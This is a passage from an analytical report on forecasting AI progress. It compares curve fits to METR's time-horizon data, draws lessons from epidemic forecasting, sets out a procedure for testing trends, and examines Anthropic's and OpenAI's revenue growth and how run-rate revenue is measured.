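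All four curves fitted almost equally well. Moss scored each on how well it predicts observations left out of the fit, and treats the differences, at most about six points, as a tie. But the curves' forecasts were years apart. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a horizon of one month and one of 125 years. The forecasting group AI Futures uses the 125-year horizon as a threshold for AI that can automate coding.

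| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none |

Much of the disagreement comes from how far the forecasts extend. METR's newer estimates run from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, the last model in the reanalysis, which is fewer than seven doublings. If a year has 2,000 working hours, reaching 125 years would take more than 15 further doublings. Over that distance, differences in curvature too small to see in the data lead to very different forecasts.

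Moss also fitted a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The fit barely changed the range of plausible dates Moss had assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

The post's other main claim is weaker. Moss concluded that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks pull down the success rate at every length. METR staff replied that their method already accounts for much of this variation, and Moss acknowledged misdescribing it. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had treated errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty. The dispute is much more about how long the horizons are than about how fast they grow. In Moss's results,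 switching from the more generous definition of 80% success to the stricter one delays the forecasts by 10 to 20 months.

### How both results can be right

Epoch AI found that the pace changed in the past, while Moss found that the data don't determine the future path. Even when a series has clearly sped up, it can be consistent with a steady new pace, further acceleration or a later plateau.

The two studies also covered different periods. Moss's main analysis uses only the models in METR's newer suite, which begins at about the time of the change, leaving little earlier growth for comparison. With the older models added, Moss saw a kink that the smooth curves fit poorly, which agrees with Epoch AI's finding, but did not fit a line with a break.

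Moss and Epoch AI also tested the curves differently. Moss left out single observations from within the period, where the four curves nearly coincide, so they predict the missing results almost equally well. Epoch AI left out everything after a cut-off date, which is a harder test and closer to forecasting. But it mainly tested predictions six months ahead, when several curves were still close together. Neither test can rank the curves by accuracy five years ahead, because no one has five years of later data.

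METR's task suite reached its 16-hour limit just as the curves were due to separate, so new measurements can't settle the question as they ordinarily would. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizon would grow from GPT-5.2's 6 hours to that limit in about six months.

### How far modelling choices move METR's estimates

Both studies take the time horizons or the underlying task results as given. In a note for METR in March 2026, Barry examined how much the horizons themselves depend on choices in the analysis. An error in METR's software prompted the note. The software had penalized steep curves, which made each model's estimated success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

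The choice of tasks matters most. With only about 230 tasks, a different but equally reasonable set could often halve or double a model's estimated horizon. METR's published intervals include this uncertainty, but not the effect of the choices described below.

Barry also tried about a dozen alternatives to METR's logistic curve of success against task length. These alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted groups of tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope.

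Excluding METR's public tasks makes little difference for most models, but it cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from a few research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the results are probably legitimate and show how much a few tasks can matter.

The human times are uncertain too. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. Barry estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, the estimated reduction in the horizon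 was about a third, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

These changes affect the newest models most, so they alter the shape of the curve as well as its height. The next table shows the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about a year later.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
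| METR's published figure | 12 h | 3.3 months |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 4.1 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.2 months |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 5.0 months |

The calculation keeps Sonnet's horizon fixed, which is roughly right because Barry found small changes for older models. Growth is faster than METR's original seven-month doubling in every row. It accelerated further during 2025 and early 2026 in some rows but not others, so the evidence for a break in the trend is stronger than the evidence for a curve that keeps steepening.

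### Turning points in epidemics

Better measurement would narrow these ranges, but forecasters still could not tell from an early series when the turning point will come. Epidemiologists have the clearest evidence of this because they know why epidemics grow and stop, and they can check their forecasts within weeks.

Castro and colleagues fitted a model of infection and lockdown to COVID-19 cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted past cases closely, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. They estimated only a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak under the existing lockdown. Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and the epidemic peaked around 18 April. The tighter lockdown may have caused the peak, so the peak doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Still, three weeks beforehand, the close fit to past cases was not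 enough to determine whether the curve would flatten or keep growing exponentially.

They then removed measurement error by generating artificial data from their own equations. A fit to the growth phase still allowed widely different forecasts, and more data did not always narrow the range, because exponential growth turns tiny differences in the estimated rates into large differences later.

Other outbreaks gave similar results. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that analysts of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto could not have detected any of its three turning points until 5 to 10 days after it occurred. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only after the data had passed the turning point.

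A slowdown is also hard to interpret, because the series could be approaching a ceiling or settling into a slower exponential. In the model by Castro and colleagues, a lockdown that is too weak bends the curve for a while, and then the epidemic grows exponentially again at a lower rate. If METR's time horizon began to double every eight months instead of every four, the first few observations would fit both explanations. AI forecasters are in a weaker position than epidemiologists, who know that the size of the population limits an epidemic.

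### A test for any series

The following procedure requires only a spreadsheet and a series with a date for each value.

1. Before looking at the chart, write down what the series measures, which observations count and when the series starts. Give a reason for the start date that does not come from the series itself. If you include only record-setting values, repeat the test with all comparable values.

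2. Check the unit. On a scale with no true zero, such as the ECI, test only whether equal periods bring equal gains. Otherwise, take logarithms and use them in all the steps that follow.

3. Estimate the error e in a typical value, as a fraction. The growth rate between two values is then uncertain by about 2e divided by the time between them. Choose a gap long enough to make this much smaller than the growth rate, and plot the growth rates against the level. A flat row of points suggests an exponential, a falling row an S-curve and a rising row superexponential growth.

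4. Fit at least three curves by the same method: an exponential, one that can slow down and one that can speed up. Look for runs of observations on the same side of a curve, and ignore R².

5. Hold back the most recent observations, fit the curves to the rest and compare their predictions with what happened. Then move the cut-off forward by one observation and repeat. Judge the curves by their average percentage error at the distance you care about. If you want a two-year forecast, a good record at six months is not enough.

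6. Remove each observation in turn, especially the first and the last, and move the start date by a year in each direction. If the best curve changes, treat the leading curves as tied.

7. Work out which ceilings the data could hide. A logistic series falls below its matching exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so errors of size e can hide any ceiling higher than the latest value divided by e. With errors of 40%, the ceiling could be as low as 2.5 times the latest value. With errors of 10%, it could be as low as ten times that value. Treat this as a rough guide, because many independent observations can do better and shared errors can do worse.

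8. Extend all the curves that remain, and find the date when their forecasts differ by more than the measurement error. Up to that date, the choice of curve hardly matters. After it, give the whole range of forecasts, and record the value on that date that would rule out each curve.

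## What the revenue of AI companies shows

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that an AI company's revenue can keep multiplying at a similar rate for years. The company published them in October 2026 in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, so revenue rose 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. If the last quarter brings in $12.7 billion, which is less than the third quarter did, 2026 will be a third year of roughly tenfold growth.

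Dario Amodei's rounder series of $100 million, $1 billion and $9–10 billion describes the annual pace of sales at the end of each year, so it is higher than the yearly totals. The two series agree well. If sales grow smoothly by a factor of ten every year, the year's total is (1 − 1/10) / ln 10, or 39%, of the year-end pace. Anthropic's totals were 41% of that pace in 2023, 39% in 2024 and about half in 2025, which suggests that growth had slowed towards the end of 2025.

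### Epoch AI's combined series

One company can grow fast just by taking customers from another, so *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, combines the run-rate revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. The growth rates and doubling times below follow from the newsletter's yearly multiples.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth per year | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
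|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1bn to $6.5bn | 3.1-fold | 1.13 | 7.4 months |
| 2025 | $6.5bn to $30bn | 4.7-fold | 1.55 | 5.4 months |
| 2026, to August | $30bn to $105bn | 7.5-fold | 2.01 | 4.1 months |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year, as You and Bye point out. These two companies were growing several times as fast at a hundred times that revenue. Their combined growth rate also rose as their revenue increased, which is characteristic of superexponential growth.

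However, the sum of two exponentials with different growth rates always has a rising growth rate. The combined rate is the average of the two companies' rates, weighted by revenue, and the faster company's weight keeps increasing. For example, if Anthropic started 2024 at $0.1 billion and grew tenfold a year, while OpenAI started at $2 billion and grew threefold, their combined revenue would go from $2.1 billion to $7 billion, $28 billion and $154 billion. It would grow 3.3-fold, 4-fold and 5.5-fold, although neither company had sped up. Anthropic's actual share of the total rose from about 5% at the start of 2024 to 62% in August 2026. This shift explains most of the acceleration between 2024 and 2025, but only part of the acceleration in 2026, when Anthropic's own growth also sped up.

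### Anthropic's revenue by quarter

Quarterly accounts show more detail. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) takes three of the figures below from the amended S-1. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2026, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the second quarter of 2025. The first and last quarters of 2025 are calculated by subtraction from the half-year and full-year totals. The German investors' article *Anthropic Aktie* gives all seven quarters multiplied by four, and its figures match.

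| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $0.373bn | – | – | – |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $0.787bn | 111% | 2.99 | 2.8 months |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | $1.382bn | 76% | 2.25 | 3.7 months |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $2.05bn | 48% | 1.58 | 5.3 months |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.73bn | 131% | 3.34 | 2.5 months |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.56bn | 144% | 3.57 | 2.3 months |
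| Jul–Sep 2026 | $16.96bn | 47% | 1.53 | 5.4 months |

Revenue must grow 78% a quarter to grow tenfold in a year. Anthropic's growth was clearly above that rate in three quarters, just below it in one and well below it in two, so it varied widely from quarter to quarter even though the yearly multiples were steady.

Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, although its accounts to the end of 2025 had suggested an S-curve with a ceiling of about $3 billion a quarter. Its growth rate had fallen from 2.99 to 2.25 to 1.58 as revenue rose. On a chart of growth rate against revenue, a line through the first and last of those points reaches zero at about $3 billion a quarter, which would be the ceiling of a logistic curve. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of revenue over the same period has an R² of 0.98, but its errors show the pattern of a slowing series.

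By the middle of 2026 the same chart pointed to superexponential growth. The doubling time had shrunk from 5.3 months to 2.5 and then 2.3, and revenue had risen more than fivefold in half a year. Even if growth had stayed at 144% a quarter, third-quarter revenue would have been $28 billion, but it was 40% lower.

In October 2026, with the third quarter complete, the evidence supported both a curve that levels off and an exponential. A line through the last two growth rates implies a revenue ceiling of about $19 billion a quarter, or $76 billion a year. A single exponential fitted to the logarithms of all seven quarters gives a doubling time of 3.2 months and an R² of 0.99. Its errors are large, with revenue 21% below the curve at the end of 2025 and 23% above it in mid-2026, but they show no consistent upward or downward curvature.

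Company accounts are precise enough to treat these swings as real changes in growth. The series is still hard to extrapolate, because one successful product can change the growth rate within a quarter, and seven quarters contain only one or two such events.

Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier smooths the swings. On that basis, revenue rose 12.7-fold in the first quarter of 2026, 14.7-fold in the second and 12.3-fold in the third. All three multiples include the jump at the start of 2026, so they are closer to one observation than to three and support an exponential less strongly than their similarity suggests.

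### The run rate up to October 2026

Anthropic's run-rate revenue is available for more dates than its accounts are. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025) reports that it rose from about $1 billion in December 2024 to $2 billion in March 2025 and $3 billion in May. A Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), put it above $5 billion in August and near $7 billion in October. The next table continues the series. Several dates are approximate because Anthropic has announced only that revenue had passed a certain amount by then.

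| Date | Run rate | Average rise per month since the previous date | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9bn | – | – |
| 6 April 2026 | $30bn | $7bn | 46% |
| Mid-May 2026 | $47bn | $13bn | 41% |
| End of July 2026 | $65bn | $7bn | 14% |
| 30 September 2026 | $71bn | $3bn | 4% |
| 31 October 2026 | $81bn | $10bn | 14% |

The summer slowdown is sharper in the run rate than in the accounts. Growth of 4% a month multiplies revenue by 1.6 in a year, while growth of 14% a month multiplies it by almost five. A line through the last two quarterly growth rates implies an S-curve with a ceiling of $76 billion. The October figure is above that ceiling, so this S-curve lasted no longer than the one an observer would have drawn at the end of 2025.

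Anthropic's run-rate figures closely matched its accounts for the third quarter, although run rates in general deserve suspicion. Dividing the run rates for the end of July and September by 12 gives estimates of revenue in those months. Taking August as halfway between them brings the total for the quarter to $17.0 billion, and the accounts show $16.96 billion.

### OpenAI's path

OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its revenue figures come from company statements, investor documents and leaks. Its revenue was $28 million in 2022, and its run rate reached $1 billion during 2023. The run rate was about $5.5 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) gives $20 billion for the end of 2025 and $40 billion for the summer of 2026.

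Over whole years, OpenAI's revenue growth is close to exponential. The run rate tripled in 2024, rose about 3.6-fold in 2025 and tripled again between August 2025 and August 2026. Within 2026, growth slowed and then sped up. In the spring the run rate was only about $25 billion, and The Next Web (2026) describes several missed monthly revenue targets as customers moved to Google and Anthropic. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). It grew 18% in the second quarter, a doubling time of 13 months, and 49% in the third, a doubling time of just over five months. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, the original report, links the rebound to demand for newer models and business products.

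The recovery then paused. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI ended November with a run rate of $50 billion, about the same as in September. A curve drawn from only OpenAI's first two quarters of 2026 could have shown growth levelling off, while one drawn from only the last two could have been as steep as Anthropic's.

### How companies calculate run-rate revenue

The usual method is to multiply one month's revenue by 12. Anthropic instead multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two. A 28-day window always has four of each weekday, so the number of weekends in a month does not affect the result. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted this formula in May from a Reuters columnist, who attributed it to an unnamed source. Anthropic's later filing contains the same formula.

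Multiplying a month's sales by 12 or 13 doesn't change the growth rate, because it scales both values equally, but a month's sales are noisier than a quarter's. In the first half of 2026, 83% of Anthropic's revenue depended on usage, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). If the share was the same in October, a 5% swing in usage over those 28 days would have moved the run rate by $3.4 billion, a third of that month's rise. If both the September and October figures could be off by 5%, October's growth rate of about 1.6 a year could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.8, which is 1.5-fold to 16-fold growth over a year.

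A few large customers add to the noise. Anthropic's five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one of average size among them would have cancelled a month of summer growth. Anthropic also estimates that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The run rate can include these sales, which disappear if Anthropic closes the accounts. Removing 6% of revenue from the third quarter alone would have cut that quarter's growth from 47% to 38%.

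A run rate based on a short period can mislead, as OpenAI's advertising business shows. In early December 2026 the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the business's annualized run rate at $3 billion. *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, explains that Friar had extrapolated from one day, Cyber Monday, when American retailers advertise heavily, and had cautioned that the business would need time to sustain that level. The run rate before the holiday period was $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

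Companies also choose when to publish. Willison noted in May that Anthropic regularly included its run rate in announcements of funding rounds and partnerships. The $30 billion figure came with an expanded deal with Google and Broadcom, and the $47 billion figure with a $65 billion fundraising. Companies have little reason to publish after a weak month, so a chart of these figures probably overrepresents good months. The figures also come at irregular intervals, and "surpassed $30 billion" is only a lower limit. If the true figure on 6 April was $33 billion, growth over the following weeks was about 31% a month instead of 41%. Since the S-1, Anthropic has had to report weak quarters as well as strong ones.

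### Gross and net booking of cloud sales

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud platform, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. You and Bye explain that Anthropic reports the full price as revenue (gross booking), while OpenAI reports only its share (net booking). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $25, either AI company earns $75, but Anthropic reports revenue of $100 and a cost of $25, while OpenAI reports revenue of $75.

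This difference caused public confusion in the autumn of 2026. Media reports in late September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but in October *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) traces the lower figure to documents for OpenAI's investors. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure, which CNBC gave as $68 billion, included gross revenue from partnerships so that investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Comparing the $70 billion with August's $40 billion would suggest that revenue had risen 75% in about a month, when it had risen 25% on the net basis.

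If the CNBC account is right, the two companies were almost level at the end of September, at $71 billion for Anthropic and $68 billion for OpenAI. The published figures of $71 billion and $50 billion make Anthropic look about 40% larger. Epoch AI's combined series also mixes accounting methods by adding a gross figure to a net one.

Gross booking distorts levels much more than growth rates. If partners keep a constant share k of all sales, then

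net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − k)

and both grow at exactly the same rate. Only a change in k matters. OpenAI's two figures imply a k of about 26%. If Anthropic's partners had gone from keeping nothing to keeping 26% within a single year, a tenfold rise in gross revenue would still have been a 7.4-fold rise in net revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) also concludes that Anthropic's growth is exceptional on a net basis, though it advises investors to work from net revenue.

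### Revenue counted twice

Adding up AI companies' revenue counts some money more than once. Coding start-ups such as Cursor build their products on models from companies like Anthropic. If a programmer pays a start-up $20 and the start-up pays Anthropic $12 of it, the two companies report a total of $32 in revenue, although the programmer spent only $20. The same happens when one developer pays to use another's model to train its own. The customers who broke Anthropic's terms probably included AI labs doing this.

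The combined series for OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoids double counting because it leaves out the start-ups, which an estimate for the whole industry has to include. The research publication Exponential View removed the duplicates and estimated the industry's revenue at an annual pace of about $175 billion in June 2026, according to You and Bye. Like gross booking, double counting affects a growth rate only if the duplicated share of revenue changes. It would have made growth look too fast if AI companies had come to make a larger share of their sales to one another.

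Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of their investment comes back to them as cloud sales. Ehsan concludes that outsiders cannot easily separate the cloud sales that the investments paid for from those that Anthropic would have generated anyway. This affects cloud growth at Amazon and Alphabet rather than Anthropic's revenue, which does not include investors' money.

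### The slowdown of the third quarter of 2026

Sceptics see the third quarter as the start of a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Henry Blodget, who became known as an analyst in the dotcom boom, calculated that monthly revenue growth fell more steeply, from 88% in February to 4% in September (The Irish Times). Little of the revenue comes from subscriptions, so customers can cut their spending quickly. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

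The dollar increase in Anthropic's quarterly revenue also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. This is stronger evidence of an S-curve than a falling growth rate, because on an S-curve the increases shrink only after the inflection point.

Those who expect fast growth to continue reply that 47% a quarter compounds to more than fourfold a year, which no company of this size had achieved before 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi put "only" in quotation marks when describing an early estimate of 45%, attributed the slower quarter to stronger competing models, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The $10 billion rise in the run rate during October is the first evidence of that pick-up. The accounts also contain a precedent for it, since growth was 48% at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters on record.

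Two other explanations account for less. Anthropic attributes about $600 million of lost revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts, and adding it back raises growth only from 47% to 52%. The company also mentions seasonal swings in usage, but the 2025 accounts show no sign of a summer dip. Growth would have recovered in the fourth quarter after such a dip, but it fell from 76% in the third quarter to 48% in the fourth. However, 2025 is only one year, and business customers made up less of the total then.

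*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's growth sped up just as Anthropic's slowed. The shift between the companies explains some of Anthropic's slowdown but not all of it, because their combined growth also fell, from 75% to 48%. Together they took in $10.4 billion in the first quarter, $18.3 billion in the second and $27.0 billion in the third. But unlike Anthropic's own gains, the combined quarterly gains were still rising, from $7.8 billion to $8.7 billion, so the combined series does not yet look like an S-curve past its inflection point.

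More recent figures suggest slower growth. If OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of October, the combined run rate rose 8% that month, from $121 billion to $131 billion. That is a pace of about 2.6-fold a year, slower than in any period of Epoch AI's series, even though October was a good month for Anthropic. This estimate is based on a single month, and errors of 5% in the run rates could raise the pace to more than sevenfold or reduce it to no growth at all.

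Quarterly growth lags behind the monthly pace, so the reply that 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year also has a weakness. The 47% compares average revenue in July to September with the average in April to June, so it includes much of the growth that took place in May and June. Because of the same lag, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, 19% more than in the third, even if Anthropic's run rate stayed at $81 billion after October. If the run rate kept growing by 14% a month, revenue would be about $23 billion, a rise of 37%. Repeating the third quarter's 47% would require revenue of about $25 billion.

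## Whether revenue rises because capability rises

Dario Amodei described revenue as a second exponential that follows from the growth of capability. The two have risen together since 2023, but revenue would probably have risen for a while even if the models had stopped improving, because many potential buyers had not yet tried them. Splitting revenue into price and quantity helps show how much of its growth could come from better models.

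### Price and quantity

Revenue is the price of a unit of AI use multiplied by the number of units sold, so

growth rate of revenue = growth rate of price + growth rate of quantity

AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. A better model can raise revenue because customers may pay more per token and give the model more work. But competition pushes down the price of any particular level of ability. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely with the method. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a calculation by Mozilla that the price of GPT-4-level output fell 50-fold in three years, or 3.7-fold a year. *The Price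 of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold a year on one mathematics contest to 1,000-fold a year at some performance levels.

What a price fall does to revenue depends on how strongly customers respond. Suppose the quantity sold is

Q = A × P^(−ε)

where P is the price, A is a constant and ε measures the response. Revenue is then A × P^(1−ε). If the price falls 13-fold, revenue rises 1.7-fold when ε is 1.2 but drops by 40% when ε is 0.8. Optimists expect the stronger response, which Bloomberg Opinion (2026) links to the Jevons paradox, the idea that people use more of a resource in total as it becomes cheaper to use.

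AI companies avoid much of this price fall by replacing their products quickly. Anthropic disclosed that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A company that stopped improving its models would lose revenue as cheaper ones caught up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Revenue therefore depends on a company's lead over cheaper models as well as on how capable its own are. If every company improved equally fast, customers could gain a great deal while sellers earned little more.

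Customers pay extra for quality, up to a point. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July 2026 although its tokens cost more. But Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes billing data from 70,000 companies that use the payment firm Ramp. In July, 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8 and only 8% to the stronger, more expensive Fable 5.

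### Diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a product through its possible buyers. It follows an S-curve even if the product never improves. At first, few people use the product and can recommend it, so sales are small but grow fast in proportion. Later, few possible buyers remain. The simplest version is the logistic equation

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/M)

where N is current revenue, M is what revenue would be if every possible buyer had adopted the product, and r is the growth rate while the market is nearly untouched.

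The table shows a product whose revenue would grow tenfold a year in an untouched market. In one case its market stays at $10 billion a year, and in the other a better model raises it to $100 billion at the end of year 3.

| Year | Revenue, no improvement | Growth | Revenue, better model after year 3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.1bn | – | $0.1bn | – |
| 1 | $0.9bn | 9.2-fold | $0.9bn | 9.2-fold |
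| 2 | $5.0bn | 5.5-fold | $5.0bn | 5.5-fold |
| 3 | $9.1bn | 1.8-fold | $9.1bn | 1.8-fold |
| 4 | $9.9bn | 1.1-fold | $50bn | 5.5-fold |
| 5 | $10.0bn | 1.0-fold | $91bn | 1.8-fold |

During the first two years, revenue multiplies 50-fold without any gain in capability, so revenue growth in that period alone can't show whether the models are improving.

You and Bye ask whether each step in AI capability creates its own diffusion curve, in which case revenue can keep growing for as long as the models improve. The alternative is that frontier AI as a whole has one market that fills up, and better models then bring in less and less new money. They expect diffusion to slow considerably after a few years, but think a lot of it is still to come. They write that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even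 if capability stops improving then. That would require diffusion alone to more than triple revenue.

The equation also covers a market that grows at a steady rate g because models keep improving. If g is smaller than r, revenue settles at a fixed share of the market, 1 − g/r, and grows at rate g, so capability determines how fast revenue grows. If g is larger than r, buyers cannot keep up, and revenue grows at r however fast the models improve. The Decoder reports that Daniela Amodei described this possibility to CNBC when she said that adoption could stall for "human reasons" such as slow purchasing and the time companies need to change how they work.

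### The threshold account

You and Bye suggest that AI revenue comes in bursts, when models become good enough for a new kind of use. GPT-3 was a niche product. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, and then GPT-4 raised OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tenfold during 2023, to $1 billion. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024. They place the second burst around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, became reliable. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached over $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

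Steady progress in capability can produce such a jump because delegation pays only above a certain success rate. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes and checking an agent's attempt takes 20. If the attempt fails, the programmer does the task anyway. With a success rate of p, the programmer spends an average of

20 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes

which is less than 60 once p passes one third. An agent with a 30% success rate is a waste of time and one with 40% saves some. Revenue jumps if many tasks cross that line at about the same time. If tasks differ widely in how hard they are to do and check, they cross it one after another and revenue rises smoothly.

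The timing fits Anthropic's accounts, in which quarterly growth declined through 2025 and then more than doubled in early 2026. But Anthropic was already growing about tenfold a year before Opus 4.5, so the threshold can explain why growth sped up but not the growth that came before. A single burst also fits OpenAI's revenue poorly. In the table, a product that never improves has almost stopped growing three years after its fastest year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that OpenAI's revenue grew steadily at 3.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025, and it tripled again in the following year. Either ChatGPT's original market must have been very large, or later models must have kept enlarging it.

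Two bursts are also little evidence for a rule, and You and Bye picked out the thresholds after revenue had jumped. The account would be easier to test if its supporters named the next threshold in advance. They mention two candidates, agents that can carry out large projects and agents that automate office work outside programming. If no new threshold is crossed, they think growth might slow quickly, as it did in 2024.

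### What else moves revenue

A shortage of computing power limits how much an AI company can sell. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run outside tools on their flat monthly fees and began charging for that use by the token. International Business Times' *Anthropic Shifts Claude AI to Pay-As-You-Go Pricing for Third-Party Tools* ties the change to demand that strained the company's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew nearly sixfold in the year to August 2026. Their revenue can outgrow capacity only while they take a larger share of the world's chips, use more of their own chips for paying customers, or earn more from each chip.

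Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing cost rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Grandhi (2026) in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*. Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter implies a fall to about $1.70. Higher prices explain part of the fall, since $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term contracts. Anthropic's filing, quoted in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes these as significantly more expensive than its long-term ones.

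Most of Anthropic's computing power does not serve customers. Grandhi attributes only $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion the company spent in the first half of 2026 to paying customers. Anthropic's own staff use Claude heavily, and the value of their usage at customer prices grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). Revenue and capability can therefore diverge, because moving computing power from customers to research can speed up a company's model development while slowing its sales.

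Customers also move between labs, which changes a company's revenue without any change in what AI can do. Switching is easy for large firms. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 81% of 100 chief information officers surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm invested in OpenAI, said they used at least three families of models. Bloomberg Opinion notes that Microsoft and Meta have cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems. Adding up several labs' revenue removes some of this effect, but not the revenue lost when customers switch to their own models.

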